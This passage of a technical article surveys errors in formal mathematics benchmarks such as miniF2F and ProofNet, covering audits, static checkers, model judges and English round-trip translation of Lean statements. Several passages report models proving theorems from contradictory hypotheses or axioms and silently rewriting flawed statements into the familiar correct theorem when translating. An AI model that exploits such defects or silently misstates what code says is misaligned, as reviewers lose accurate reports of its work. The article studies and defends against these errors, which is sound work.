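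Sixteen statements were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half of the benchmark. In one, a real number *r* satisfies *r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3, and the task is to show that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. Mathlib's power function gives negative numbers a value other than their real cube root, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 instead of −2. Some negative values of *r* therefore satisfy the hypothesis but make *r*³ + 1/*r*³ negative.

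Far more statements were too easy than were unprovable. When the researchers tested provers on the changed problems, they listed 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified. If these groups and the 16 unprovable statements do not overlap, the total is 185, or 38%, which is consistent with the figure of about 40%. The paper's claim that most problems are simpler than intended must use a broader count.

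Some of these simplifications do not change the mathematics. One problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The Lean version explicitly assumed that the three denominators are not zero, which anyone reading the equation would take for granted. The audit counted this as a simplification because the assumptions save the prover some work, and the theorem holds in Lean without them. Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where *y* = *x*² meets *x* + *y* = 1. The Lean version gave the points coordinates (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), required both points to lie on both curves, and assumed *a* ≠ *c*. Most mathematicians would call that faithful, but the audit classed it as excessively simplified and replaced it with a statement about sets of points in the plane.

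Chen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether each Lean statement means the same as the English printed beside it. Their six annotators were doctoral students who work with Lean. Two of them judged each statement independently, and a third, senior annotator reviewed their comments and made the final decision. By this standard, about 80 of the 488 miniF2F statements were wrong. The annotators were strict in one respect, because they marked a statement as incorrect if the Lean version contained an answer that the English asked for but did not give.

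The two teams may also have read different Lean code. miniF2F began in Lean 3, and several groups have since separately translated it into Lean 4 and corrected it. An error rate for miniF2F means little unless readers know which version was checked.

### Why the corrected benchmark raised one score and lowered another

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* comes with two corrected versions of the benchmark. In v2s, the English and Lean statements match, and both contain the answer. In v2c, both follow the original competition wording, so the system has to find the answer or choose it from the options.

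The paper's headline result is that the best complete pipeline scored 70% on the corrected benchmark, against 40% on the original. Its detailed results suggest that these figures belong to two different provers, since the 40% matches DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on the original test half and the 70% matches Goedel-V2's score on v2s. When the same prover is used on both versions, the gain is about 20 points, from 40.2% to 60.2% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and from 49.2% to 69.7% for Goedel-V2.

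The results for Goedel-V2 on the test half show where the gain came from. The Kimina autoformalizer did the translation in both pipeline rows.

| What the researchers measured | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, with credit for every accepted proof | 77.5% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Pipeline, with no credit for excessively simplified problems | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |
| Prover alone, starting from the benchmark's own Lean | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

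On the original benchmark, 28 points of the pipeline's score came from proofs of problems much easier than the intended ones, compared with fewer than 5 points on v2s. The system proved slightly fewer theorems on v2s because the corrected problems are harder, but nearly all of its proofs were of the intended problems.

Correcting only the Lean could not have done this, because a pipeline starts from the English. One problem gives the equation √(*x* + √(*x* + √(*x* + ⋯))) = 9 and asks for *x*, which is 72. Kimina translated the original wording into a very long but finite chain of nested square roots instead of the infinite expression. The benchmark's own Lean statement had a different fault. It concluded that 9 = √(*x* + 9) instead of giving the value of *x*. The corrected English describes a sequence that tends to 9, in which each term is the square root of the sum of *x* and the previous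 term. The corrected Lean concludes that *x* = 72. Kimina translated the new English correctly.

Part of the improvement on v2s came from the team adding missing answers to the English statements, so the system no longer had to find them. On v2c, which withholds the answers, Goedel-V2 gained 12 points over the original, compared with 20 on v2s.

### How the criterion changes the rate

ProofNet did worse than miniF2F in the audit by Chen and colleagues, who marked about 143 of its 371 statements incorrect. One exercise is to prove that a root of a certain polynomial with constant term √11 is algebraic of degree at most 80. The Lean version replaces √11 with 11 and "at most 80" with "less than 80".

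*Ground False* reports that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements (28%) are mathematically false and another 100 (27%) are not false but do not match their sources. Deciding whether a statement is false takes much less judgment than deciding whether it matches its source, because a proof or a counterexample can settle it. Apart from exercises that are false in the textbook too, 104 is close to the lowest count of wrong statements that any reasonable criterion would give for ProofNet.

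Chen's team labelled all 859 statements from the two benchmarks to make a set called ConsistencyCheck. Zhao and colleagues drew 300 of them, 150 labelled consistent and 150 labelled inconsistent, to compare a direct judge with a more structured audit. They then checked the labels against the single criterion that a formal statement is consistent only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. The model Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the statements without seeing the earlier labels, and the researchers confirmed every decision.

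All 150 inconsistent statements stayed inconsistent. Of the 150 consistent ones, 94 met the criterion and 56 did not:

- 36 were equivalent to the text, but only by an argument. For example, a variable might range over more values than the text allows, with the other hypotheses ruling out the extra ones.
- 12 relied on a reading or an assumption that the text does not state. One exercise asks for a proof that normal operators on complex inner-product spaces always have square roots. The Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout but the exercise does not mention.
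- 8 were not equivalent to the text at all. In one, two permutations σ and τ move no element in common. The Lean version says instead that every element is moved by exactly one of them. Together with the hypothesis that στ is the identity, this is impossible, so the statement is vacuous.

Only the last group consists of clear oversights by the original annotators. The other 48 labels changed because the definition of a faithful statement changed. The finite-dimensional version of the operator exercise is faithful under a definition based on the *intended* mathematics, but Zhao's team deliberately rejects it. They argue that accepting statements whose equivalence has to be argued would require a limit on the argument's length, and that no such limit is clear-cut. Their rule is sensible for a library in which later proofs build on each statement, but stricter than necessary for a benchmark,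 where an equivalent statement usually still tests the right problem. The relabelling is also not independent of the audit, because the team had built the same criterion into the audit before scoring it on the new labels.

The sample contains equal numbers of both labels by design, so its overall error rate says nothing about the benchmarks. But it allows a rough estimate. The original labels amount to about 223 errors in 859 statements. Applying the proportions from the sample to the other 636 gives:

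| What counts as an error | Estimated share of the 859 statements |
|---|---|
| The original labels | 26% |
| Also the statements that are not equivalent to the text | 30% |
| Also those that rely on an unstated reading or assumption | 36% |
| Also those that are equivalent only by an argument | 54% |

These proportions come from only 150 statements, so the last figure could be off by about six points. Even so, the error rate for the same Lean code can be either 30% or over 50%, depending on whether "the same statement" means logically equivalent or visibly the same.

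### What automatic checks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote static checkers, programs that examine Lean statements for known hazards without needing a proof or the English text. They ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks. The 13 are seven versions of miniF2F, two each of FormalMATH and ProofNet, and one each of ProverBench and CombiBench. Together they contain 10,318 statements.

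Most of the checkers look for a totalized function and then try to prove a *guard*, a condition under which the function has its ordinary meaning. The guard is *b* ≠ 0 for *a*/*b*, *b* ≤ *a* for *a* − *b* with natural numbers, and *x* ≥ 0 for √*x*. The checker tries to prove the guard from the statement's hypotheses with three Lean tactics: `assumption` looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies it, and `omega` handles linear arithmetic. The checker issues a warning only if all three fail. A statement with the hypothesis *b* > 0 therefore passes, even if it does not list *b* ≠ 0 separately.

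A FormalMATH problem shows the kind of error this can find. It compares the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, for positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. The correct answer is that *N* contains all of *M* plus the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so the guard for the subtraction is 4*b* ≤ *b*². No tactic can prove this guard, because it is false for *b* = 1, 2 and 3. In those cases Lean evaluates *b*² − 4*b* as 0 and the whole expression as 5, so *N* loses 1 and 2. This makes *N* a proper subset of *M*, which reverses the answer.

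Other checkers look for statements that are certainly defective. One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, in search of a counterexample. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. An earlier CombiBench statement had such a contradiction. The problem concerns an infinite word *W* whose *smallest* period is *N*, and the formalizer wrote:

```
-- before
∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'
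-- after
∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬Function.Periodic W N'
```

The faulty hypothesis is that no natural number below *N* is a period. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so the natural number 0 counts as a period of every word in Lean. The hypothesis can never hold, and a model proved the theorem from the contradiction alone. The error is easy to miss in English, where "no smaller number is a period" sounds correct.

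The checkers produced 4,833 findings, and the paper describes 398 of them as certified by a machine-checkable proof that the statement is unprovable or vacuous. That overstates the result, because half of the 398 are *axioms* in ProverBench, which Lean accepts without proof. In a May 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute warned that some ProverBench problems introduce contradictory axioms, from which a model could prove anything. However, finding an axiom does not show that it is contradictory. The paper's own example of an unsound axiom, that −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1 whenever *a* > −1, is true. Such an axiom is still a defect, because it lets a model assume what it may be supposed to prove, but it does not make a statement unprovable or vacuous.

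Ammanamanchi and colleagues stress that neither total is an error rate. The same problem can appear in several versions, and two of the miniF2F versions contain identical statements divided differently. One statement can also set off several warnings, which is why ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems. Some warnings are false alarms. The researchers examined 55 from ProverBench and found that 13 of the statements did have a guard, in a form the checker could not recognize. Even when a guard is missing, the omission may be harmless, as with the equation containing √(1 + *a*) in the previous section.

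The checkers also miss most errors of meaning. They certified defects in at most 5 of ProofNet's original 371 statements, though human readers found well over a hundred unfaithful ones. A program without access to the source cannot detect, for example, that the Lean version of an IMO problem states the inequality but omits the question of when equality holds.

Corrections reduced the number of certified defects in one Lean 4 version of miniF2F from 13 in November 2023 to 6 in a later revision. The checkers also reported 8 defects in each of the two corrected versions from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, including 3 counterexamples. However, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports a formal proof of every statement in those versions. A statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the released files differ from the ones that were proved or the checker made a mistake.

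### A model as auditor

To find errors of meaning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models the English and Lean statements together. They used 92 problems that already had labels from community reports and from comparisons between versions. For each problem, a model answered six separate yes-or-no questions, one for each type of error, such as a wrong domain or a missing condition, giving 552 answers in total.

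GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87%, and 30% of its alarms were correct. Both models did best on wrong definitions and missing or extra conditions. Claude did worst on translation errors, such as wrong connectives or contradictory premises. GPT-5.2 was also weak on these, but did worst on faults in the English problem.

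The low precision is partly due to the scoring. If a model notices a real error but reports it under the wrong type, that counts as both a false alarm and a miss. A reviewer who only wants to know which statements to recheck would therefore find the alarms more useful than the 24% precision suggests. The 92 problems came from places where people had already reported errors, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common errors are or how many alarms a model would raise on a mostly correct benchmark.

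### How errors move a prover's score

To measure how much unprovable statements lower scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with certified defects from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is small, but it shows that the provers' scores on the faulty statements had understated their ability.

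Weakening a statement instead makes it easier to prove. One exercise is to show that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* dividing 312. The Lean version leaves out the conditions that *p* is prime and that it divides 312. With *p* = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity and is always normal, so the exercise becomes trivial. ProofNet#, the hand-corrected version of ProofNet, restores many such conditions. It has 371 problems, and the 186 mentioned earlier are its test half. Ammanamanchi's team reports that provers score lower on ProofNet# than on the original, but does not say by how much.

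Both kinds of error can occur in one benchmark, and their effects on a prover's score can cancel. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 formal statements are impossible to prove, another 10 are so weak that any prover can solve them, and the remaining 80 are correct. Suppose also that a prover would solve half of each group if all the statements were correct. It loses 5 points on the impossible statements and gains 5 on the weak ones, so it still scores 50 even though a fifth of the statements are wrong.

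| Score if every statement were correct | Lost on impossible statements | Gained on weak statements | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 80 | 8 | 2 | 74 |

The errors cancel exactly for only the middle prover. They raise the weak prover's score and lower the strong one's, so a true gap of 60 points between them shrinks to 48.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, correcting the two kinds of error had partly offsetting effects on a prover's score. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 5 more of the 244 test problems when the team repaired the 13 unprovable statements, and 17 fewer when the team restored the difficulty of the 85 simplified ones. The net loss of 12 problems is about 5 percentage points, close to the actual fall in the prover's score from 73.4% to 68.1%. For the strongest provers, the unprovable statements matter more, because they capped the possible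 score on the original test half at 94.7%.

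## Writing the English version of a formal statement

A round trip begins with an English translation of the formal statement that keeps every mistake, even obvious slips that most translators would quietly correct, because the reviewer is looking for those mistakes. The procedure is to isolate the statement, collect the definitions it uses, remove names and comments that reveal the intended theorem, and then translate the rest without looking at the original informal statement.

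### Preparing the code

Isolating the statement mostly means deleting the proof, but a theorem can also depend on lines above it. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that formalizes research mathematics in Lean. One of the paper's prompts defines the statement as everything between the keyword `theorem` or `lemma` and the sign `:=`. For Erdős Problem 944, that rule would leave out the vertex set, which the formalizer had declared earlier in the file. The rule also fails when a theorem has no `:=`, as happened with one of 150 theorems in another of the team's tests. Letting Lean print the statement is safer. The command `#check @` followed by the theorem's name shows the statement as Lean parsed it, including any variables from earlier lines. For Problem 944, the vertex set would come first, before *k* and *r*.

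The translator also needs the definitions. Jana and colleagues use a program that traces what each theorem depends on and puts it all into one stand-alone file. A language model is slightly less reliable at tracing dependencies. In *SaltBench*, a study of how instructions change the work of coding agents, Hickey (2026) gave a Gemini model whole Lean files and asked whether each file's main declaration used certain constants, directly or through a helper. The model was right about 97% of the time. The translator has to read library definitions themselves, since a familiar name like `Partition` can mislead. This is manageable for a handful of definitions but not for dozens.

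Names and comments can reveal the intended theorem to the translator. Benchmark files often have the English problem in a comment above the theorem, and a name such as `brouwer` may be enough for a model to recite the theorem from memory. The theorem and any definitions made in the file can be given neutral names such as `T` and `P`, as long as the content of the definitions is kept. Library names have to stay, because the translator needs them to look up the library's definitions.

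Wu and colleagues give two translations by Codex of the Casorati-Weierstrass theorem, which is about a complex function near a point where it behaves very badly. Only one of the two inputs included the theorem's name. With the name, Codex made the function well behaved at that point and assumed only that neither it nor its inverse is constant nearby. The resulting statement is false, for example for *f*(*z*) = *z* on a disc. Without the name, Codex produced a correct theorem. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that including a theorem's name can make a translation worse.

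The translation should cover everything in the code. Jana and colleagues instruct coding agents to translate every definition, structure, binder, hypothesis and conclusion, as well as *instance arguments*, which appear in square brackets and give a type its mathematical structure. For example, `[Field K]` makes *K* a field. Someone who skips the brackets will not notice that a theorem meant for rings has been stated only for fields.

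### One statement, two translations

Suppose the source statement is that (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) + 1 = *n*² for every integer *n* ≥ 0. A translator writes it in Lean with natural numbers:

```
theorem T (n : ℕ) :
  (n - 1) * (n + 1) + 1 = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

A fluent English version is:

> For every natural number *n*, the product of *n* minus one and *n* plus one, plus one, is *n* squared.

A literal version is:

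> For every natural number *n*, including 0, let *m* be *n* − 1, or 0 if *n* is 0. Then *m*(*n* + 1) + 1 = *n*².

The fluent version matches the source, so a reviewer would accept the formal statement. The literal version prompts the reviewer to try *n* = 0, where the left side is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 and the right side is 0. The formal statement is therefore false, although the source is true at *n* = 0 because (−1)(1) + 1 = 0.

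A literal version can also raise a false alarm. If the translator had written the theorem as (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) = *n*² − 1, both sides would be 0 at *n* = 0 and the formal statement would be true. The English would still contain two warnings about zero, and the reviewer would have to work out that they don't make the statement false.

A request for precision is not enough to get the literal version from a model, because "*n* minus one" is already a precise transcription of `n - 1`. The prompt has to ask for the conventional values explicitly. A suitable set of instructions would be:

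- Give the type of every variable, and write "including 0" for natural numbers.
- Wherever an operation has a conventional value outside its usual domain, give that value and say when it applies. Examples are subtraction of natural numbers, division by zero and square roots of negative numbers.
- Include every hypothesis, even one that looks redundant, and every structure in square brackets.
- Write out the meaning of each definition made in the file.
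- If the statement looks false, trivial or misprinted, translate it as it stands and mention the suspicion separately.

These instructions target the errors that auditors have documented. Anyone who adopts them should first test them on statements with known faults, since models differ in how well they follow such instructions.

Jana and colleagues warn their agents that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, but they put the warning in the checklist for comparing the English with the source, not in the instructions for writing the English. If the English reads "*n* minus one", a reviewer who does not look at the Lean has to notice the words "natural number" and remember the convention.

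### A translator built from rules

Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller wrote InformalLean, a prototype program that translates Lean by fixed rules, without a language model. It turns a Lean file into an interactive web page (Miller 2025, *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*).

For each variable, the program builds a record containing a name, a noun, and any adjectives and further phrases, then uses it to fill in a sentence pattern. If *f* is a function from *X* to *Y* and a hypothesis makes it injective, the noun is "function" and the adjective is "injective", so the program writes "Let *f* : *X* → *Y* be an injective function." The record also includes each word's article, so the program can write "a function" but "an injective function". Further phrases go at the end, as in "for all finite types *T* with decidable equality". When consecutive variables have compatible records, the program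 introduces them in one sentence.

The vocabulary comes from extensions, which users write to match Lean concepts with English words. In 2025 the extensions mainly covered topology and left out most of Mathlib, which had about 103,000 definitions. Massot and Miller also still had to write by hand the code that turns a theorem's parameters into records. Miller planned to release the program once the format for extensions was settled, and said the project would need help to cover Mathlib.

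The program's output is meant to be "not wrong". Ambiguous, unclear or incomplete text counts as a bug, but is still better than a false statement. This standard is reasonable for following a proof but too lenient for checking a statement, because a reviewer who sees no "non-zero" in the English cannot tell whether the program left it out or the code never had it.

One clear advantage of rules is that corrections are permanent. Once someone adds "or zero" to the rule for subtracting natural numbers, every later translation will include it. Miller argues that better training and prompting make a language model's errors less likely but do not eliminate them. The people who write a rule can also take responsibility for translations they have never read.

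In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) wrote sentence templates for each kind of proof step and had GPT-4.1-mini fill in the gaps, using English explanations of the library definitions. One of the researchers graded 1,242 translated steps. More than 80% were correct with the templates, compared with about 50% without them. However, the templates also increased the number of steps with false content, so the improvement must have come from clearer or more complete text. These percentages are for proof steps and may not hold for theorem statements.

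### Silent repair

A language model can translate any Lean statement, including one that uses concepts no extension covers. But it may recognize the theorem and write the standard version instead of translating the code. If the code contains a mistake, this *silent repair* produces an English statement of the correct theorem, so comparing it with the original theorem reveals no error.

The formal statement of Erdős Problem 1054 contains a limit superior, the ratio *f*(*n*)/*n* and an infinity sign, so a model could easily translate it as "Is the limit superior of *f*(*n*)/*n* infinite?" That is the source's question, but a misplaced bracket gives the code a different meaning.

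A 2022 translation by Codex also shifts towards the familiar version of a theorem. An Isabelle lemma on the mean value theorem assumes that a function has a derivative at every point of the closed interval from *a* to *b*. Codex wrote that the function is "differentiable on (*a*, *b*)", which leaves out the endpoints. Textbooks word the theorem that way, but they also require the function to be continuous on the whole closed interval, which Codex omitted. Codex's version is false for a function that is 0 everywhere except at *b*, where it is 1.

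Models also make such corrections in the opposite direction. Jana and colleagues report that, on a benchmark called FaithformBench, models very often silently correct an invalid step in an English proof when they formalize it.

The main defence is blind informalization, in which the model translates the Lean into English without seeing the source statement. The AIPROVER team uses it for one purpose, but not for scoring systems. For scoring, the team gives a judge model both the source statement and the Lean file, and the model has to translate the Lean into English and then decide whether the translation makes the same claim as the source. The prompt includes a warning not to assume that the two match, but the model can see the intended theorem throughout. The required answer format makes this worse, because the model has to restate the source's claim before translating the Lean.

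For coding agents that use their system, the same researchers prescribe a blind translation, in which the agent writes down what the theorem asserts from the Lean alone before comparing it with the source. They say that rereading the source first "anchors you to what the text meant". The agent has already read the source once to plan the formalization, however, so its translation is not truly blind. For the final check, they therefore recommend using a fresh subagent that receives only the Lean file.

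If a judge silently repaired an error in the formal statement, it would matter most for the 71 textbook problems in the team's benchmark, where this comparison is the only test of meaning. For the other 700 problems, the judges also compare the Lean with a version in Mizar, an older proof assistant. In both cases, two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, must agree that the formal statement is correct. This helps catch errors peculiar to one model, but both could still make the same repair if the theorem is very familiar.

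### How accurate the translations are

In 2022, Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of informalization by having Codex translate 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions, chosen by an Isabelle expert, into English. Of the translations, 36 were coherent and 29 (76%) were "more-or-less correct". Codex did far worse at formalizing competition problems, but the standard for informalization was also looser. The researchers assumed that a reader would supply obvious context and correct obvious mistakes, which a reviewer looking for misformalizations has to avoid doing.

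One example of a major error is Codex's English version of the Central Limit Theorem. The Isabelle version assumes that the random variables are independent and all have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance σ². Codex left out "the same distribution", and without it the theorem is false. Suppose that the variables *X*ₙ are independent and that *X*ₙ is *n* or −*n*, each with probability 1/(2*n*²), and otherwise 0. Every *X*ₙ has mean 0 and variance 1, but with probability 1 only finitely many are non-zero. The sum of the first *n* variables divided by √*n* therefore tends to 0, not to a normal distribution.

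Several of the other translations would also cause trouble in a round trip:

- The library theorem is that the terms 1/(*n* + 1)² add up to π²/6, where *n* starts at 0. Codex started the sum at 1, which makes the total π²/6 − 1.
- Picard's great theorem concerns a function that never takes two different values *a* and *b*. Codex left out that *a* and *b* are different.
- Brouwer's theorem lost the condition that the set is non-empty. Codex's sentence is word for word the English that it failed to formalize in the earlier Brouwer example.
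- A theorem that a product of spaces is compact if and only if it is empty or every factor is compact became a one-way claim about finitely many factors.

An omission in the English usually causes a false alarm. A reviewer who notices that "the same distribution" is missing will look for it in the code, find it and lose a few minutes. Leaving out a hypothesis that the code should not have does more harm, because the English then matches the source and the error goes unnoticed.

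Models have improved a lot since Codex, but Jana and colleagues still cite this experiment and *ProofNet* (2023) to support their claim that language models informalize far more accurately than they formalize.

More recently, Hickey tested whether a coding agent's explanations of its own Lean code are true. The agent worked on programming problems with formal specifications and was prompted to restate its main Lean statement in words, explain why it holds and add a one-line comment to each helper. A sentence counted as false if a model reading it objected and a separate session, with the whole Lean file, agreed with the objection. By this standard, 39 of 915 sentences (4.3%) were false.

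All 39 false sentences were in the longer explanations, not in one-line comments. Mistakes by the confirming session could account for 7 to 10 of them, but the count also leaves out any false sentences the readers missed. The figure covers what the agent wrote about why its statements hold, as well as its informalizations. Hickey found no significant difference from an agent that had not been asked for explanations, but that agent had produced only 39 sentences to compare.

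If 4.3% of sentences are false and the errors occur at random, about one in five explanations of five sentences would contain at least one false sentence. In practice the errors probably cluster in the harder problems.

### Choosing a style and a translator

A literal translation is better for finding errors in types and boundary cases, but long ones are tiring to read. An idiomatic translation helps a specialist see the theorem as a whole and notice an odd condition, such as the one in Green's problem. Jana and colleagues asked for textbook-quality prose when they translated nearly 19,000 Lean theorems, but they wanted training data for a model, not a way to check the Lean. A reviewer who is checking a statement should compare the literal version with the source, with an idiomatic version alongside if the literal one is hard to follow.

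Unfolding a definition means replacing its name with its content. This would have exposed the problem with `Partition`, but the unfolding has to stop somewhere, because definitions in Mathlib rest on many layers of other definitions. A workable compromise is to unfold everything defined in the file, then name each library concept and briefly explain it. Hattrori and colleagues had a model write such explanations for all of Mathlib, starting with the most basic files so that later explanations could draw on earlier ones. Their entry for "even", for example, describes an element that is the sum of some element with itself. A mistake in a basic entry could spread to entries that depend on it, so a person should check the ones that a statement uses.

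Several independent translations take more work than one, but their disagreements show the reviewer which part of the code to reread. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models may both write the textbook version of a famous theorem instead of translating the code.

The model that wrote the Lean statement is a poor choice of translator, even in a new session with no memory of the source. If it mistakenly used `p ∣ 0` for "*p* is a zero divisor", as in the error that Dai and colleagues found, it may well translate it back as "zero divisor". Jana and colleagues found that their own agent could not reliably judge the statements it wrote. On 509 training problems, it produced 205 correct formalizations and 173 complete proofs of the wrong theorem, and five rounds of attempts to teach it to tell the difference failed. A different model is less likely to make the same mistake, though models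 trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

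## Comparing the English version with the intended theorem

The last step of a round trip is to go through the English version and the source clause by clause. A faulty problem in ProverBench makes good practice. The source gives the general integer solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* stands for *y* − 2*x*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the Lean version:

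```
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation
  (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
  x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
  x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n := sorry
```

The arrow means "implies". A literal translation is:

> For all integers *x*, *y* and *u* and every natural number *n*, including 0, if *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, then *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

| Source | English version of the Lean | What went wrong |
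|---|---|---|
| *u* stands for *y* − 2*x* | *u* is any integer | The definition of *u* is missing |
| Each solution belongs to some *n* | The formula holds for every *n* | The quantifier is wrong |
| The formula gives all the solutions and nothing else | Every solution satisfies the formula | The converse is missing |

The Lean statement is false. The equation holds for *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, but with *u* = 0 and *n* = 0 the conclusion becomes 0 = 1.

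A reviewer could repair all three faults by defining *u*, writing "for some *n*" and changing the implication to "if and only if". The English would then match the source, but the source's theorem is itself false. Substituting *y* = *u* + 2*x* turns the equation into *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, an example of Pell's equation. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, its solutions come from *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, whereas the source swaps *u* and *x*. For *n* = 1, the correct formula gives *u* = 2, *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides of the original equation are 16. The source's formula gives *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

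Even the corrected formula misses the solution *x* = 0, *y* = −1 if *n* is a natural number, because *u* is then always positive. Covering every integer solution requires negative values of *n* and a plus-or-minus sign.

Models make the same oversight when the source is wrong. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, give an example from the data released with *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how well models translate university mathematics into Lean. The source concerns a function *f* that is complex-differentiable on a region containing the closed unit disc, with *f*(0) ≠ 0. It claims that some constant *C* satisfies

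|1 − Σ *f*⁽ᵏ⁾(0)*z*ᵏ/(*k*! *f*(0))| ≤ *C*|*z*|ᵐ⁺¹

for every natural number *m* and every *z* in the disc, where *k* runs from 0 to *m*. For *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ and *m* = 1, the left side is |*z*| and the right side is *C*|*z*|². No constant works when *z* is close to 0. Replacing the 1 with *f*(*z*)/*f*(0) would make the claim true, so the source probably has a slip there. The Lean version reproduces the slip exactly, and the round trip and every direct judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted it. Only a numerical test caught the error. Trying one small case of the source, as with *n* = 1 above, is therefore a sensible addition to any comparison.

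### Differences that do no harm

In Exercise 3.8 of Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, *T* is a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space *V* to a vector space *W*. The exercise is to prove that *V* has a subspace *U* such that *T* maps *U* onto the whole range of *T*, and *U* shares only the zero vector with the null space of *T*, the set of vectors that *T* sends to 0. ProofNet's Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and a reader comparing a literal English version with the exercise would notice the omission at once.

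Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a defect because they consider the hypothesis essential, but the theorem holds without it. Given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. Let *U* be a complement of the null space. Then every vector *v* can be written as *u* + *k*, with *u* in *U* and *k* in the null space, so *Tv* = *Tu*, and *U* has both required properties. The Lean version is a true theorem that includes the exercise as a special case.

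Finite dimension does matter in Exercise 7.9, where the task is to prove that a normal operator on a complex inner-product space is self-adjoint exactly when all its eigenvalues are real. This time the Lean version includes finite dimension and the English text omits it, because the textbook assumes it throughout. Zhao and colleagues note that one direction can fail without it. For example, on the space of square-summable sequences that are infinite in both directions, the operator that shifts each sequence by one place is normal and has no eigenvalues. All of its eigenvalues are therefore trivially real, but it is not self-adjoint.

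A comparison therefore has to establish how each difference affects the theorem. In their audit of a formalized textbook, Meek and colleagues asked a model whether the formal statement implies the source and whether the source implies the formal statement. If both answers are yes, they classify the formal statement as faithful. If only the first is yes, they classify it as stronger, which they also accept. If the first is no, they classify it as different.

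These questions are useful only if "implies" means that a short, direct argument leads from one statement to the other, since in formal logic any true statement implies any other. Zhao and colleagues allow a formal statement to assume less than the source or conclude more, a rule that covers many cases. Dropping *H* from "*A* and *H* imply *G*" leaves a statement from which the source follows, but dropping it from "*A* implies *G* and *H*" loses part of the result. The stronger statement may be false, as Codex's version of Brouwer's theorem was, so the reviewer also has to check whether it holds.

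Models often make mistakes in this comparison. One theorem in the textbook that Meek's team audited states an identity for three matrices and assumes that they are positive semi-definite. The identity does not need this assumption, and the Lean version drops it. The model classified the Lean version as different, and the researchers call that classification correct, but under their own rules the Lean version should count as stronger.

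In another case, the book calls a matrix stable if *some* constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users of Mathlib would write "there exists a constant" when they apply it. The model treated the input as an extra assumption and rejected the definition, which the researchers considered faithful.

### Does a round trip beat a direct judge?

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, ran both methods on the same formal statements. They took PutnamBench problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq and edited the formal statements by fixed rules. Some rules change the meaning by negating the statement or replacing "for all" with "there exists". In Lean, they also changed numbers and made inequalities stricter or looser.

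Other rules preserve the meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation. Without these controls, a judge could score well just by noticing which statements someone had edited. In Lean, the team kept a control only if Lean could prove it equivalent to the original. In Isabelle and Rocq, the meaning-preserving rules are logical laws that hold for any statement. The Lean set has 293 originals, 338 controls and 665 statements with a changed meaning.

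In the round trip, Claude Haiku 4.5 translates the formal statement into English without seeing the source, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the English with the source without seeing the formal statement. For comparison, the team also tested two versions of Sonnet as a direct judge. One received only the source, the formal statement and its context. The other, the informed judge, also received the list of harmless rewrites and common errors that the round trip's judge had.

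The score is *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful statements the method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones it flags. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Informed direct judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Round trip, with a judge that also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
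| Round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

The round trip beat the informed judge by 5 to 6 points in each language. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, it found fewer of the defects than the judge did, as the two parts of the score show. The first column and the counts below are approximate, calculated from the published figures.

| Method, on Lean | Faithful statements accepted | Defect recall | False alarms (of 631) | Missed defects (of 665) |
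|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed direct judge | 70.5% | 95.9% | 186 | 27 |
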